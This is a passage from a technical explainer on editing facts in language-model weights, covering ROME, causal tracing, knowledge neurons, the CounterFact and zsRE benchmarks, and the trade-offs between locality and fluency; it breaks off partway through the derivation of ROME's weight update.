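# Editing Facts and Style in the Weights of Language Models, and How Edits Damage Fluency

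## What model editing changes and what it must leave alone

Model editing means changing a few weights of a trained language model so that it gives a chosen new output while its other outputs stay the same. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses in every later computation.) Suppose a model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and an editor wants "Paris". The editor calculates a small change to one or more weight matrices, adds it, and saves the result. The edited model should then say that the Space Needle is in Paris, however the question is worded. It should also still say that Seattle's other landmarks are in Seattle and write as fluently as before, which has proved harder to achieve.

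Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this landmark in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to present ROME, a method that many later papers use as a baseline. Researchers like false facts of this kind because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so a new answer must come from the edit. In practice, though, the aim is usually to make a model's answers correct. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) wrote *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* because models learn some facts wrongly and other facts go out of date. In one example, their edit changed a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek".

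Retraining the model on corrected text would also work, but few can afford it. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small amount of new text, costs far less. But it often overwrites knowledge the model already had, as Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

One can also leave the weights alone and write the new fact into the prompt. This takes little compute and is easy to undo. But someone has to supply the fact again every time, it takes up room in a limited context, and the result depends on the phrasing, a weakness that Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues discuss in *From Weights to Activations* (2026). The model also doesn't always use the new fact. In the tests of *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025), an "Imagine that..." style prefix reached an edit success of only 0.61 out of 1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,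 an open model from Meta.

A system that searches a store of new facts and puts only the relevant ones into the prompt does much better. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that one such system outperformed all of the weight-editing methods they compared it with, which covered a wide range. The search and the longer prompt slowed the model down, whereas an edited model runs exactly as fast as the original. So accuracy is no longer the best argument for editing weights, but speed is still a reason to do it, and so is research. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how a model stores knowledge, and explicitly not as a practical way to update one on a large scale.

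### The parts of a transformer that editing touches

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For every token it holds a vector, the hidden state, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model of 1.5 billion parameters on which much early editing research took place, has 48 of them. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds two contributions to it:

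$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ comes from the layer's attention part, and $m$ comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The hidden state is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the sum at the last token of the prompt. All later layers receive what one layer adds as part of their input, so changing a single matrix can have effects throughout the model.

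Attention is the part that moves information between tokens, and in models of the GPT kind it moves it only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. In the example prompt, information about the Space Needle has to travel from "Needle" to "downtown" before the model can predict a city there. The MLP layer, by contrast, processes every token separately, through two weight matrices:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

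The input $x$ is a rescaled copy of the token's running sum, which already includes the contribution of the layer's attention part. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands $x$, typically to four times its length, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function $\sigma$ then suppresses the negative entries, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, returns the vector to its original length. If that length is $d$, the two matrices together hold $8d^2$ weights and the attention part holds $4d^2$, so the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's layer weights.

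### The MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation of what all these weights do, which had been unclear, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP layer.) In their terms, each neuron, or entry of the expanded vector, has a key and a value. The key is the neuron's set of weights in the first matrix, which determines what inputs activate it. The value is its vector in the second matrix. The layer's output is the sum of these values, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

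Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. If a neuron's output vector encodes what should come next, its top token should often match the actual next token in the text fragment that activates it most. This almost never happened in the lowest ten layers. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is thousands of times better than chance but still small. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. It therefore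 seems unlikely that one could find a single "Seattle neuron" and rewrite it.

Meng and colleagues kept the idea of a memory and dropped the single neuron. In their version, which locate-then-edit methods have since adopted, the key is the whole vector that enters the second matrix, and the value is the vector which that matrix returns for it:

$$v = W_{proj}\,k$$

(These keys are unrelated to attention keys.) Their causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores one internal state at a time to see how much of the right answer returns. It pointed to the MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject. In those layers, at "Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. Locate-then-edit methods first find the layers that matter for a fact, then compute a change to their weights. In the simplest case, the editor leaves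 the first matrix alone, so that "Space Needle" still produces the same key, and changes the second so that this key returns a value that leads to "Paris".

A matrix stores all its key-value pairs in the same weights, not in separate slots. If all the keys were orthogonal, an editor could change one value without affecting the others. But there are far more possible keys than independent directions, so keys overlap, and changing the value for one key also changes the values for others. To limit this, editors take a sample of keys from ordinary text, called preserved keys, and look for the change that produces the new value while disturbing the preserved keys' values as little as possible.

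### What counts as a good edit

In model editing, a fact has three parts: a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Each edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

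*Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), gives the usual definitions of success. Here $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the edited one, $x$ is a prompt and $y^*$ is its new answer. Edit success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits for which $f'(x) = y^*$. Generalization is the share of reworded prompts $x'$ for which $f'(x') = y^*$. Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts outside the edit for which $f'$ and $f$ give the same answer.

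That last condition requires preserving the original model's output even when it is wrong. If the original model misplaced some other landmark, a perfectly local edit leaves that mistake in place. De Cao and colleagues defended this on practical grounds, arguing that a company that has analysed and tested its model's predictions does not want them to shift because someone corrected one unrelated fact.

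The line between a reworded question and a different one is less clear than the definitions suggest. Someone who accepts that the Space Needle is in Paris should also accept that it is in France. Ren and colleagues treat such consequences, other names for the subject, and reversed questions as a separate requirement called portability, which they note many studies have left out.

All of these tests can be run on a single short answer, so a model can pass them and still write badly. Meng and colleagues used the editor of De Cao and colleagues to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. In the edited model's continuation, Curie "wrote medicine medicine medicine medicine". Editing papers therefore also require fluent text after the edit, which they usually check with n-gram entropy, a score that falls when generated text repeats itself.

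### zsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the test cases. Levy, Seo and colleagues built the first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), for *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), which recast extracting relations from text as answering questions. De Cao and colleagues later adopted it for model editing. Each record now contains a question, its subject, the new answer, some rephrased questions and some unrelated ones, according to *MindBridge* (2025). The version in the EasyEdit software has 163,196 records for training, 1,037 for editing and 19,086 for evaluation. Papers often use a sample of these records; *LOKI* (2026), for instance, uses 1,000 of the editing records.

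zsRE's weakness is that its unrelated questions come from anywhere in the dataset. An edit to a fact about the Space Needle is unlikely to change the answer to a question about a random footballer. When Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the unrelated questions stayed between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent, against 24.2 for the unedited model, so either all seven editors were harmless or the test could not detect the harm.

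The CounterFact dataset has 21,919 records for testing edits. Each record gives a false object to replace the true one, and the model should at first assign the false object a lower probability. Each record also includes two reworded prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the original object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which the model should still place in Paris. An edit succeeds when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, succeeded on every edit and on 96.6 per cent of the reworded prompts. However, the model still gave the correct object the higher probability on only 10.3 per cent of the neighbour prompts, down from 83.0 per cent before the edit. Limiting how far any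 weight could move during fine-tuning kept that figure at 78.6 per cent, but the edit then succeeded on fewer than half of the reworded prompts.

Later methods have reduced this trade-off but not eliminated it. *KLOD* (2026) reports that its method has the highest locality of the editing methods it compares after 3,000 sequential edits, but generalizes less well as a result. Two fine-tuning methods in the same comparison score high on edit success and generalization, but their locality drops sharply on CounterFact.

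Both datasets remain standard in 2026. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the representative benchmarks and takes some of its test cases from CounterFact. But scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in what they count as giving the new answer. CounterFact's test only checks whether the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. Gao and colleagues require the first token of the new answer to be the model's top choice. Ren and colleagues let the model write out its answer and had a second model judge the meaning, and every weight-changing method then fell well short of the near-perfect scores in earlier papers.

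### One edit, many edits, and edits over time

The Space Needle example is a single edit: one fact, one change, and then the evaluation. Someone who maintains a model will have thousands of facts to change. In batch editing the editor has all of them at hand and computes one change to the weights that fits them jointly. In sequential editing the facts arrive over time, and each new change starts from the weights that the last one left behind:

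$$W_{j+1} = f(W_j,\, k_{j+1},\, v_{j+1})$$

where $f$ is now the editing method and $k_{j+1}$ and $v_{j+1}$ are the key and value of the next fact. Mixed forms exist, in which small batches follow one another.

Sequential editing is closer to how facts change in the world, but it is much more likely to damage the model. Liu and colleagues applied two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with facts from CounterFact. When they made the edits one after another, the model lost both its new facts and its general language ability after about 2,000 edits. Batch editing still worked at 10,000, so the number of facts alone cannot explain the failure. Liu and colleagues also derive a sequential update that in exact arithmetic produces the same weights as a batch edit at every step, though rounding errors can build up in practice.

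### Editing weights and steering activations

Another way to change a model's behaviour goes by the name of steering. It leaves the weights as they are and adds a vector to the model's activations, that is, its hidden states and other intermediate results, while the model runs. To obtain the vector, one can record activations on contrasting prompts ("Love" and "Hate", say) and take the difference. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer as

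$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b + m\,v$$

where $b$ is a constant vector that the layer adds anyway, $v$ is here the steering vector (not the value of a key) and the number $m$ sets its strength. Ostermann and colleagues stress that steering is reversible: set $m$ to zero and the original model is back. A weight edit stays in force until someone restores the old weights.

Steering and weight editing overlap more than they seem to. *Why Steering Works* points out that adding the scaled steering vector $m\,v$ has the same effect as changing the bias $b$, so anyone can make a steering vector permanent by writing it into the model. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into changes to weight matrices, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives a proof that vector and matrix updates can together reproduce the effect of a prompt.

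Adding a matrix $\Delta$ to $W_{proj}$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta k$, which depends on the key and can be large at "Needle" and close to zero elsewhere. A constant steering vector, by contrast, shifts the output by the same amount at every token where it is applied. This is far too broad for a fact about one landmark, but it may suit a trait such as tone, which should affect a whole text.

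## Finding where a fact is recalled

To change what an MLP layer returns at "Needle", an editor needs to know which layer to change and why to choose that token. Even a short prompt produces several hundred hidden states in GPT-2 XL, and any of them might carry the information that leads to "Seattle". Meng and colleagues designed an experiment called causal tracing to narrow down the candidates, and ROME and its successor MEMIT both use its results to choose layers.

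### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" unaltered, and the experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The other tokens stay intact, so the prompt still asks what city something is in, but most of the information about which landmark it means is gone. In GPT-J, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent on a similar prompt, in an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

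The third run starts from the same noisy input. At one token and one layer, the experimenter replaces the corrupted hidden state with the saved clean one, and the model computes everything after that point normally. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carries information the model needs for the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where this information is.

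Two differences summarize the result. Let $o$ be the right answer, $P[o]$ its probability in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h}[o]$ its probability when the experimenter restores the state $h$:

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is the probability that the noise removed. The indirect effect is the part of it that one state brings back.

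When Meng and colleagues used noise only as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small to measure what a single state contributes. Also corrupting the token after the subject weakened the effects somewhat, but the pattern remained.

### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27 per cent on the clean prompts and about 8.5 per cent on the noisy ones. The average drop, called the total effect, was 18.6 percentage points.

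Restoring a state in the last layers at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the correct answer's probability. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token. More surprisingly, restoring states in much earlier layers at the last token of the subject also had a large effect. The effect was strongest at layer 15, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

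To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over many layers. They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, with its largest effect around layer 32.

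These figures don't show whether the MLP layers recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle or merely pass along information that was already there. Meng and colleagues tested this by cutting the path through the MLP layers. They restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token as before, but held all the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could therefore influence the answer only by routes that avoid those MLP layers.

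Restoring a clean state in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. A clean state there identifies the Space Needle, but it did not help the model produce "Seattle" without working MLP layers above it. Restoring a state in the higher layers worked almost as well as before, so that state already contained what the later computation needed. The transition between these two results occurs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues found no such transition when they cut the attention path instead.

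They concluded from this that the middle MLP layers recall what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which matters for the dispute over editing discussed below.

Meng and colleagues found the same general pattern in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though at different layers. In GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, the largest model they traced, attention in the first layers at the subject's last token mattered more than in GPT-2. They took this as a sign that attention weights may store more of the facts in those models.

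### Knowledge neurons

A year earlier, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had looked for facts on a much finer scale in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. Its base version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, about 37,000 in total, and they wanted to find which of these produce "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

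Their method gives each neuron a score. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in 20 small steps, and at each step calculates the gradient, meaning how quickly the probability $P$ of the right answer changes with the activation. The score adds up these changes:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

As defined here, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the increase in the answer's probability when the neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value.

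A neuron can score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the grammar of a particular sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore worded each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. They called these knowledge neurons. They found an average of 4.13 per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

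Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The reduction was almost guaranteed, since the score used to select the neurons already measures how much each one contributes to the answer. The increase is better evidence. Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons with the highest activations for comparison, and changing these had hardly any effect in either direction.

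Dai and colleagues found the top layers and Meng and colleagues the middle ones, which may be because they studied different models and also looked in different places. Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they could not have found anything at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, the technique behind the neuron scores, on GPT-2 XL's hidden states, but the resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLP layers.

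Knowledge neurons were a poor basis for editing GPT-2 XL. Before any edit, the model preferred the false object to the true one in 22.2 per cent of the CounterFact cases that Meng and colleagues tested. An editor that rewrites the weights of knowledge neurons raised this to only 28.7 per cent. The test used another group's reimplementation of a method first developed for BERT, so it may understate the original's performance.

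Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubted that these neurons hold knowledge. They applied the same search to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the search found just two neurons, one in layer 10 for the singular words and one in layer 9 for the plural words. Suppressing them changed the probabilities of words that express number.

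The method finds a handful of neurons for a grammatical rule as readily as for a fact, so finding them doesn't show that they store facts in particular. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words appear together. The check with several wordings doesn't rule this out, because every wording of the question about Ireland's capital contains the word "Ireland", and a neuron that responds to that word would pass.

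Dai and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. They collected web sentences that mention both Ireland and Dublin. The knowledge neurons for the fact responded strongly to sentences that call Dublin the capital and weakly to sentences that mention it as a place to visit, so the two names together are not enough to produce a strong response. But the sentences with the strongest response also contain the word "capital", so neurons that detect those three words together would explain the results as well as knowledge of the fact would.

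Niu and colleagues also expect an edit to do more than produce correct answers to reworded questions. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit should also carry over to synonyms, since someone who knows that a dentist treats toothache should know that a dentist treats tooth pain. Existing editing methods did even worse on these two tests than on portability, where earlier work had found success rates of about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for simple rewording.

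This is a fair criticism of edits, but it doesn't show how the unedited model stores a fact. If the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, as Meng and colleagues believe, changing one would leave the other unchanged. Whether to call such one-way associations "knowledge" is partly a question of definition.

### Does the location predict where editing works?

If tracing shows where a model recalls a fact, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Meng and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by applying ROME, which overwrites one value in one MLP layer, at different combinations of layer and token. Edits at the subject's last token worked best, and at that token generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effect in the traces. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized badly,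 affected other subjects, or both.

Meng and colleagues also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the peak of the attention effect, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model said the tower was in Rome when the prompt matched the edit, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the model described a symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention only copies what MLP layers have recalled. It is weaker evidence than the sweep over layers and tokens, because they edited attention by fine-tuning and the MLP layer by ROME, so both the method and the location differed.

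Hase and colleagues noticed that the comparison with tracing used averages over many facts. Suppose tracing locates one fact at layer 2 and another at layer 18, while both are easiest to edit at layer 6. Averaged over many such facts, the curves for tracing and editing could still peak at roughly the same layer, even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

They therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. For 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and then used ROME to insert the false object, at nine different layers in turn. If $p$ is the new object's probability before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, their score for the edit is

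$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

which is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The correlation should have been clearly positive if facts were easier to edit where tracing locates them. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

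ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the failure at that one layer, and the tracing effect may have had little left to explain. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, but the tracing effect still added little, raising the explained variance from 27.9 to 30.3 per cent. Hase and colleagues found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with a different localization method that sets states to zero. The result also held when they kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers.

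Knowing a true fact's location might help more with erasing or strengthening it than with inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues tried erasing and strengthening facts, along with two other tasks that resemble causal tracing more closely. In one, the editor trains the model to give the answer it gave to the noisy prompt. In the other, called fact forcing, the editor trains it to give the right answer despite the noise. The table shows the share of variance in edit scores that each regression explained.

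| What the edit does | ROME: layer only | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer only | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a false object | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Reproduces the answer to the noisy prompt | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Erases the true object | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Strengthens the true object | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
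| Forces the true object despite the noise | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has no practical use, and even there it added only 3.2 percentage points. It added almost nothing for erasing a fact. The researchers recommend ignoring the traces of individual facts and always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the running sum explains why an edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact. Many layers contribute to what the model recalls about the Space Needle, and a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing shows which layers carry the information in the unedited model, while a successful edit shows where a new contribution can override it.

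Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, it shouldn't matter much which middle layer has the strongest effect for a particular fact. The results of Hase and colleagues go further, because many of the facts they tested had their strongest effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, and editing still worked.

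Layers may also not be interchangeable enough for this explanation to work. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as showing that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Hase and colleagues leave their hypothesis for others to test.

Much of the original tracing result still holds despite this criticism. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They add that nobody had yet checked the choice of token for individual facts, as they had done for the choice of layer. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to larger models or other kinds of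 knowledge.

The best layer also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer to edit with plain fine-tuning on the same task, they found layer 1 worked best in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. When they limited how far each weight could move, they chose layer 0 in both models. Tracing would not have identified any of these layers. It therefore seems safer to choose a layer by testing edits with the intended method, and to treat tracing as evidence about how the unedited model works.

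### Beyond the subject's last token

The decisive state is usually, but not always, at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues found it at "Windows" for "Windows Media Player", and at "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In both names, the first word is more informative about the answer than the last. In another case, no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

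Other kinds of content may be located elsewhere. Niu and colleagues found number neurons in the upper part of BERT, and they cite work that traced subject-verb agreement in GPT and XLNet mainly to the upper-middle layers. Other studies they cite found grammar in lower layers of BERT than meaning. Niu and colleagues think such contradictions may mean that layers are a poor way to describe where this information is. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, so their map may not apply to common sense.

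Relations also seem to have their own locations. In BERT, pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Some of the neurons that Dai and colleagues assigned to Ireland's capital may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) find a similar division in newer models between the subject and what the prompt asks about it. They replace the dense activations of each MLP layer with those of a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output while keeping most of its units, called features, at zero. Each active feature is meant to stand for a single concept, which an ordinary neuron rarely does.

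They run a prompt through the model and record which features are active at each token and layer. They then build an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly these features and the links estimate how much one node contributes to another. To estimate a link from $u$ to $v$, they multiply $u$'s activation by the gradient of $v$ with respect to it, which approximates what $v$ would lose if $u$ were zero. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct links, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The sum over all paths is

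$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the strongest contributors to each node leaves the part of the network estimated to produce the answer.

On 1,000 CounterFact prompts, about half of the remaining nodes in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B were at the prompt's last token, and more than 75 per cent were at either that token or the subject's last token. The nodes at the subject's last token were concentrated in shallow layers, and those at the prompt's last token in middle-to-deep layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers identify the subject, and that deeper MLP layers combine this with the relation at the prompt's last token to retrieve the answer.

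This gives MLP layers at the end of the prompt a larger role than causal tracing did in GPT-2 XL, where attention dominated at that point. But the two results are hard to compare because the attribution graph has no nodes for attention, which can affect the links but is never counted. Every node also counts equally, whatever its strength, so a few strong features at the subject would count for less than many weak ones at the end of the prompt.

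The token with the most nodes was not the best place to edit. The prompts "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of" both lead to "Dutch", and SCAN found the same two features active in both. One promotes words such as "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and the other promotes words such as "Korean", "Japanese" and "Indonesian". These features represent languages in general, and neither is active at any token of the subject's name. Changing them to alter Stieltjes's mother tongue would risk altering Lijphart's as well.

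Liu and colleagues then measured how well the selected features distinguish one fact from another. A useful set should overlap strongly between two wordings of the same fact and weakly between a fact and its neighbour. They defined overlap as the number of features that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. With all the selected features in Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.26 for rewordings and 0.30 for neighbours, so the full set failed to tell facts apart. With only the features active at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 for rewordings and 0.16 for neighbours. SCAN therefore makes its edits at that token, which Meng and colleagues also chose for GPT-2 XL.

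## Writing one new fact into a weight matrix

Once an editor has chosen a layer and the subject's last token, they must calculate the change to the weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs a key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle, a value $v_*$ that leads the model to "Paris", and a change to $W_{proj}$ that makes the matrix return this value for this key. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, and one edit took about two seconds on a single graphics card.

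The idea comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which treated a layer of an image generator as a memory of keys and values and overwrote one entry. After one such edit, a model that drew churches replaced the tops of the towers with treetops in all its new pictures. The edited layers contained nonlinear steps, so finding the right change required a numerical search. In a language model, $W_{proj}$ is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so a formula gives the change directly.

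### The key

To obtain a key, the editor runs a text that ends in "Space Needle" through the model and records the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at "Needle". Since attention only carries information forward, this vector contains nothing about the question, which comes later in the prompt. The key therefore represents only the subject, so an edit to its value takes effect whenever a text mentions the Space Needle, even if the text is not about its location.

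The words before the subject do affect the key, and an editor can't know what they will be. Meng and colleagues therefore put random prefixes $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and took the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates the prefixes itself. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about ROME's limits, lists some of them, such as "The U.S." and "A few weeks ago." The main text of the ROME paper gives the number of prefixes as 50, each two to ten tokens long, but its appendix gives 20. The exact number seems to matter little. Tripling the 20 prefixes left the overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and specificity) at 89.2, and adding ten much longer ones raised it to 89.3. Using no prefixes lowered it to 86.1.

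An average key is only useful if the keys from different contexts resemble each other. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares the subject's key in an original prompt with its key in a reworded one, layer by layer in GPT-J. The two keys became less similar in higher layers, and edits in those layers worked less well on reworded prompts. The lower similarity may be part of the reason, because the edit is tied to one particular key, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

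### The value

The value has to make the model answer "Paris", but no one knows beforehand which vector will do that. ROME finds it by gradient descent, which means making many small adjustments that each reduce an error. The weights stay fixed during this search. The editor replaces the MLP layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, lets the model compute the rest, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

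$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

Here $P_z$ stands for the model's predictions with $z$ in place and $P$ for its normal predictions. The prompt $p$ is "The Space Needle is in downtown", $o_*$ is the new object, "Paris", and the $x_j$ are again random prefixes. The logarithmic term shrinks as "Paris" becomes more probable.

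The other term uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "{subject} is a", here "Space Needle is a". The original model might continue with "tower" or "landmark". $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The term therefore penalizes any $z$ that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could settle on a vector that produces "Paris" by making the model treat the Space Needle as something else, such as a French restaurant.

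Meng and colleagues call such a change essence drift. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. ROME's penalty covers only one short prompt, and it doesn't always work. After a ROME edit credited Microsoft with the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

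The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if $L$ falls to 0.05. If $L$ reaches 0.05 and the penalty is zero, the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 95 per cent. GPT-2 XL rarely gives a true fact such a high probability. In the causal tracing experiment, its average probability for the right answer was 27 per cent. The CounterFact results also show this imbalance, with the true object ahead of the false one by an average of 4.8 percentage points before the edits and the false object ahead by 97.9 points afterwards. The objective has no term that keeps the new fact's probability at a normal level, so an edited fact ends up much stronger than the facts around it.

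### The insertion

With the key and value in hand, the editor needs a new matrix that stores the pair and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Write $W$ for the old $W_{proj}$ and $\hat W$ for the new one. Let the columns of $K$ be the preserved keys, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues start by assuming that $W$ is already the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimizes the sum of squared errors $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

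$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The new matrix should minimize the same error, but it must also return the new value exactly:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

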